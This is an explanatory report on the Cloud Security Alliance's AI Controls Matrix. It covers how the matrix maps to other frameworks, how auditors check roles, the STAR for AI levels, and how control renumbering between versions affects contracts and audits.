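When the Cloud Security Alliance compares the AICM with another framework, it gives each AICM control one of three results. "No gap" means the other framework fully covers the control, "partial gap" means it covers part of the control, and "full gap" means the control has no counterpart there. Bregkou gives the total for each result across all 247 controls in version 1.1.

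| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4, a German government catalogue for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST AI RMF with AI 600-1, its profile for generative AI | 18 | 119 | 110 |

Excluding full gaps, 87% of the matches with NIST are partial, compared with 69% for the AI Act and 14% for AIC4. Bregkou attributes the close fit with AIC4 to a common design, since both catalogues extend cloud security controls to AI.

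These counts show how much of the AICM other frameworks cover, so a company certified under AIC4 can estimate how much work remains to implement the AICM. They don't show how much of the AI Act a company has met by implementing the AICM, because an obligation in the Act with no counterpart in the AICM wouldn't appear in the table. Bregkou recommends the AICM as a guide for companies seeking ISO 42001 certification, which may be good advice, but the 145 full matches don't establish it.

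The ISO figure may overstate what ISO 42001 covers alone. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping* (2025), a draft for public review, was "complemented by" ISO 27001 and 27002, the general standards for information security, and the current count may still include them. That would explain why a standard for managing AI has only five full gaps against a catalogue with dozens of controls on encryption and data centres.

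The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to EU AI Act Mapping* (2025) compared each control with the Act's articles, recitals and annexes and gave a written justification. A match with a recital is weaker, because recitals explain a law without imposing duties. Version 1.1 of the mapping came out a month before the amendments of July 2026 took effect, so the insurer should check any entry that relies on Article 25.

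Summary scores can hide these differences. Bregkou rates alignment with AIUC-1 as "High" and with the AI Act as "Moderate", although AIUC-1 has more full gaps. The AIUC-1 rating is higher because AIUC-1 deliberately leaves 97 of its 104 full gaps to other standards, such as ISO 27001. Without those 97 controls, 70 of the remaining 150 have no gap and only seven have a full one. Bregkou also describes NIST's gaps as intentional, but rates that alignment "Lower".

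One of the seven remaining gaps is AIS-15, the control on prompt injection. An insurer that accepted an AIUC-1 certificate would therefore need to ask for additional evidence on that control.

### Matching controls to attacks

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has built a different kind of crosswalk, which links the older Cloud Controls Matrix to ATT&CK, MITRE's matrix of attacks on ordinary networks. Every link has the same label, "mitigates". Set relations would make no sense because the crosswalk matches protective measures to attacks, and neither side contains the other.

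The table's 792 links come from only 57 of the matrix's 207 controls. Four of the matrix's 17 domains have no links, including audit and governance, whose controls rarely stop an attacker directly. Identity and access management accounts for 249 links, almost a third.

A control linked to many attack techniques doesn't necessarily give strong protection. IAM-16, which requires companies to verify authorisation, is linked to dozens of techniques, including defacing a website and clearing a mailbox. Each link has a comment, as NIST's method would require, but IAM-16's comment is the same each time and doesn't explain how the control hinders a particular technique.

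ATT&CK has no close equivalent to an instruction hidden in a repair bill. A similar table linking the AICM to MITRE ATLAS would be more useful to the insurer, but Bregkou doesn't list one among the mappings for version 1.1.

### How an auditor checks roles and ownership

The Alliance publishes separate auditing guidelines for each of its five actors. In the edition for orchestrated service providers, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to do the following:

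- Under STA-02, check that the policy on shared responsibility defines roles explicitly, and read the contracts with model providers and application providers to see whether both sides agree.
- Under STA-03, look for a responsibility matrix and ask whether the company monitors for "unowned responsibilities" along the chain.
- Under STA-05, confirm that the company has marked every control as its own, inherited from a supplier, or the customer's, and then test those assumptions.
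- Under STA-07, test that the company operates its share, for example by checking that one customer can't reach another's data.

These steps use "SSRM" in its original sense of shared responsibility, unlike some of the implementation guidance.

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), auditors should confirm that a customer doesn't rely only on its providers' audits, but also gets an independent assessment of its own settings. If the customer postpones a repair, auditors should look for a formal decision to accept the risk.

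An auditor must also check that a company has claimed the right roles. A software firm that fine-tunes a model every April might present itself only as an application provider and leave out the controls for model providers. The auditor would find evidence of the fine-tuning in the firm's invoices for computing time or in the new file of weights each year.

Even careful audits of individual companies can miss a control that each company leaves to the other. Both sets of guidelines cover AIS-09, on input validation. The platform company's auditor looks for filters where services connect, and the insurer's auditor looks for controls suited to claims. Suppose the software firm's STA-05 list assigns AIS-09 to the customer, while the insurer's list assigns it to the provider. Each list is complete, and only someone who compares them will see that nobody filters the bills. The auditor should also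 ask for the neighbouring company's list and for the contract clause in which the named owner accepted the duty.

### STAR for AI

A company can publish the results in the STAR Registry, the Cloud Security Alliance's public record of security assessments. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes two levels. For Level 1, a company fills in the AICM questionnaire about itself. It can add a badge called Valid-AI-ted, which requires an automated evaluation of its answers. For Level 2, an independent assessor examines the AICM controls as an extension of an ISO 27001 or ISO 42001 certification or a SOC 2 report.

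The badge provides less assurance than an audit. An AI system that reads the questionnaire can detect a vague or incomplete answer, but it can't check whether the software firm has switched off its upload filter.

Level 2 has also changed since it opened in November 2025. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, a company originally needed an ISO 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and a Valid-AI-ted score. An outside auditor had examined the company's management system, but only Valid-AI-ted's automated check covered its answers about the AICM's controls. In March 2026, the Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* set out how certification bodies should assess AICM controls alongside an ISO audit. Level 2 listings from different years may therefore rest on different evidence, so a buyer should check each listing's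 date, certification route and questionnaire version.

SecurityBrief UK reports that companies listed in the registry can now also display a trustmark if they hold AIUC-1 certification for their agents.

### What changed between versions of the AICM

The Alliance released version 1.0 in July 2025 with 243 controls. In February 2026 it published auditing guidelines for version 1.0.3, which still had 243. Version 1.1 followed in June 2026 with 247. Virtualization Review lists the model security domain among the additions in 1.1, but Bregkou notes that it dates from 1.0.

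Comparing the numbering of the new guidelines with that of Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* shows that the update is larger than the increase of four suggests.

| Subject of the control | Number in 1.0.3 | Number in 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | AIS-08 | AIS-09 |
| Output validation | AIS-09 | AIS-10 |
| Security of programming interfaces (APIs) | AIS-10 | AIS-08 |
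| Breach notification | SEF-07 | SEF-08 |
| Incident response | SEF-09 | SEF-07 |
| Service agreements | STA-10 | STA-11 |
| Bill of materials | STA-16 | STA-09 |

At least 15 controls have new numbers, eight of them in the supply chain domain. The guidance on service agreements still refers to "STA-10" in places because that was the control's number in the previous version.

The Alliance changed the numbering to bring the AICM into line with version 4.1 of the Cloud Controls Matrix, so AIS-08 now means API security in both catalogues. A company that uses both no longer has to translate between them and can apply the links to ATT&CK directly. Under the old numbering, a link between API security and the abuse of cloud APIs would have pointed to input validation.

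### Effects on contracts and audits

Suppose the software firm and the insurer signed a contract in March 2026 that makes the firm responsible for AIS-08, meaning input validation. In July, an auditor working from version 1.1 asks for evidence on AIS-08, which in that version means API security. The firm submits tests of its upload filter, and the auditor records that the firm provided no evidence on API security.

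The result is worse if the contract refers to "the current edition of the AICM". The firm's duty then arguably changes from filtering repair bills to securing APIs without anyone agreeing to it, and the contract no longer assigns input validation to anyone. Citing the version and title along with the number ("AIS-08, Input Validation, AICM v1.0.3") prevents both problems.

Publishers could avoid the confusion by retiring old numbers and giving each new control the next free one. Related controls would end up scattered through the catalogue, and two catalogues could diverge, but the numbers cited in an old contract would still refer to the same controls. Publishers who do reuse numbers can publish a table of changes. Set relations work well for this, since most controls in a new edition are equal to their predecessors or slightly broader.

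Under CoSAI's versioning rule, minor versions of its framework, such as 1.1, add components, and major versions, such as 2.0, may restructure the layers. Readers can tell from the number roughly how much work to expect from an update. But even an added component needs an accountable party, so a contract that adopts CoSAI's tables "as updated" could give a company a new duty when a minor version is released.

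A new role can cause more disruption than a new number. Under the insurer's matrix, the software firm is accountable for the payment tool. If the insurer adopts the Alliance's 2026 model for agents and becomes the "Agent Owner", it takes on responsibility for everything the assistant does. The software firm still has its own duties, because a new edition of a framework can't amend a signed contract. But the firm might argue otherwise, so the companies should confirm those duties in writing. They should also list every control whose owner would change and leave last year's audit results attached to the old roles.

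A transition period helps users adjust to a revised framework. The Cloud Security Alliance, for example, accepts registry submissions under both the old and new versions of the Cloud Controls Matrix until December 2027. But for almost two years, two suppliers can have current listings based on different controls.

The Alliance plans to expand the AICM again with an annex on catastrophic risks, according to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026). It is due to finish the methods for validating the new controls this month, run pilot assessments in the first half of 2027 and publish registry entries in the second half. A contract the insurer signs now will probably still be in force then, so it should specify who decides whether the new controls apply and who pays for them.
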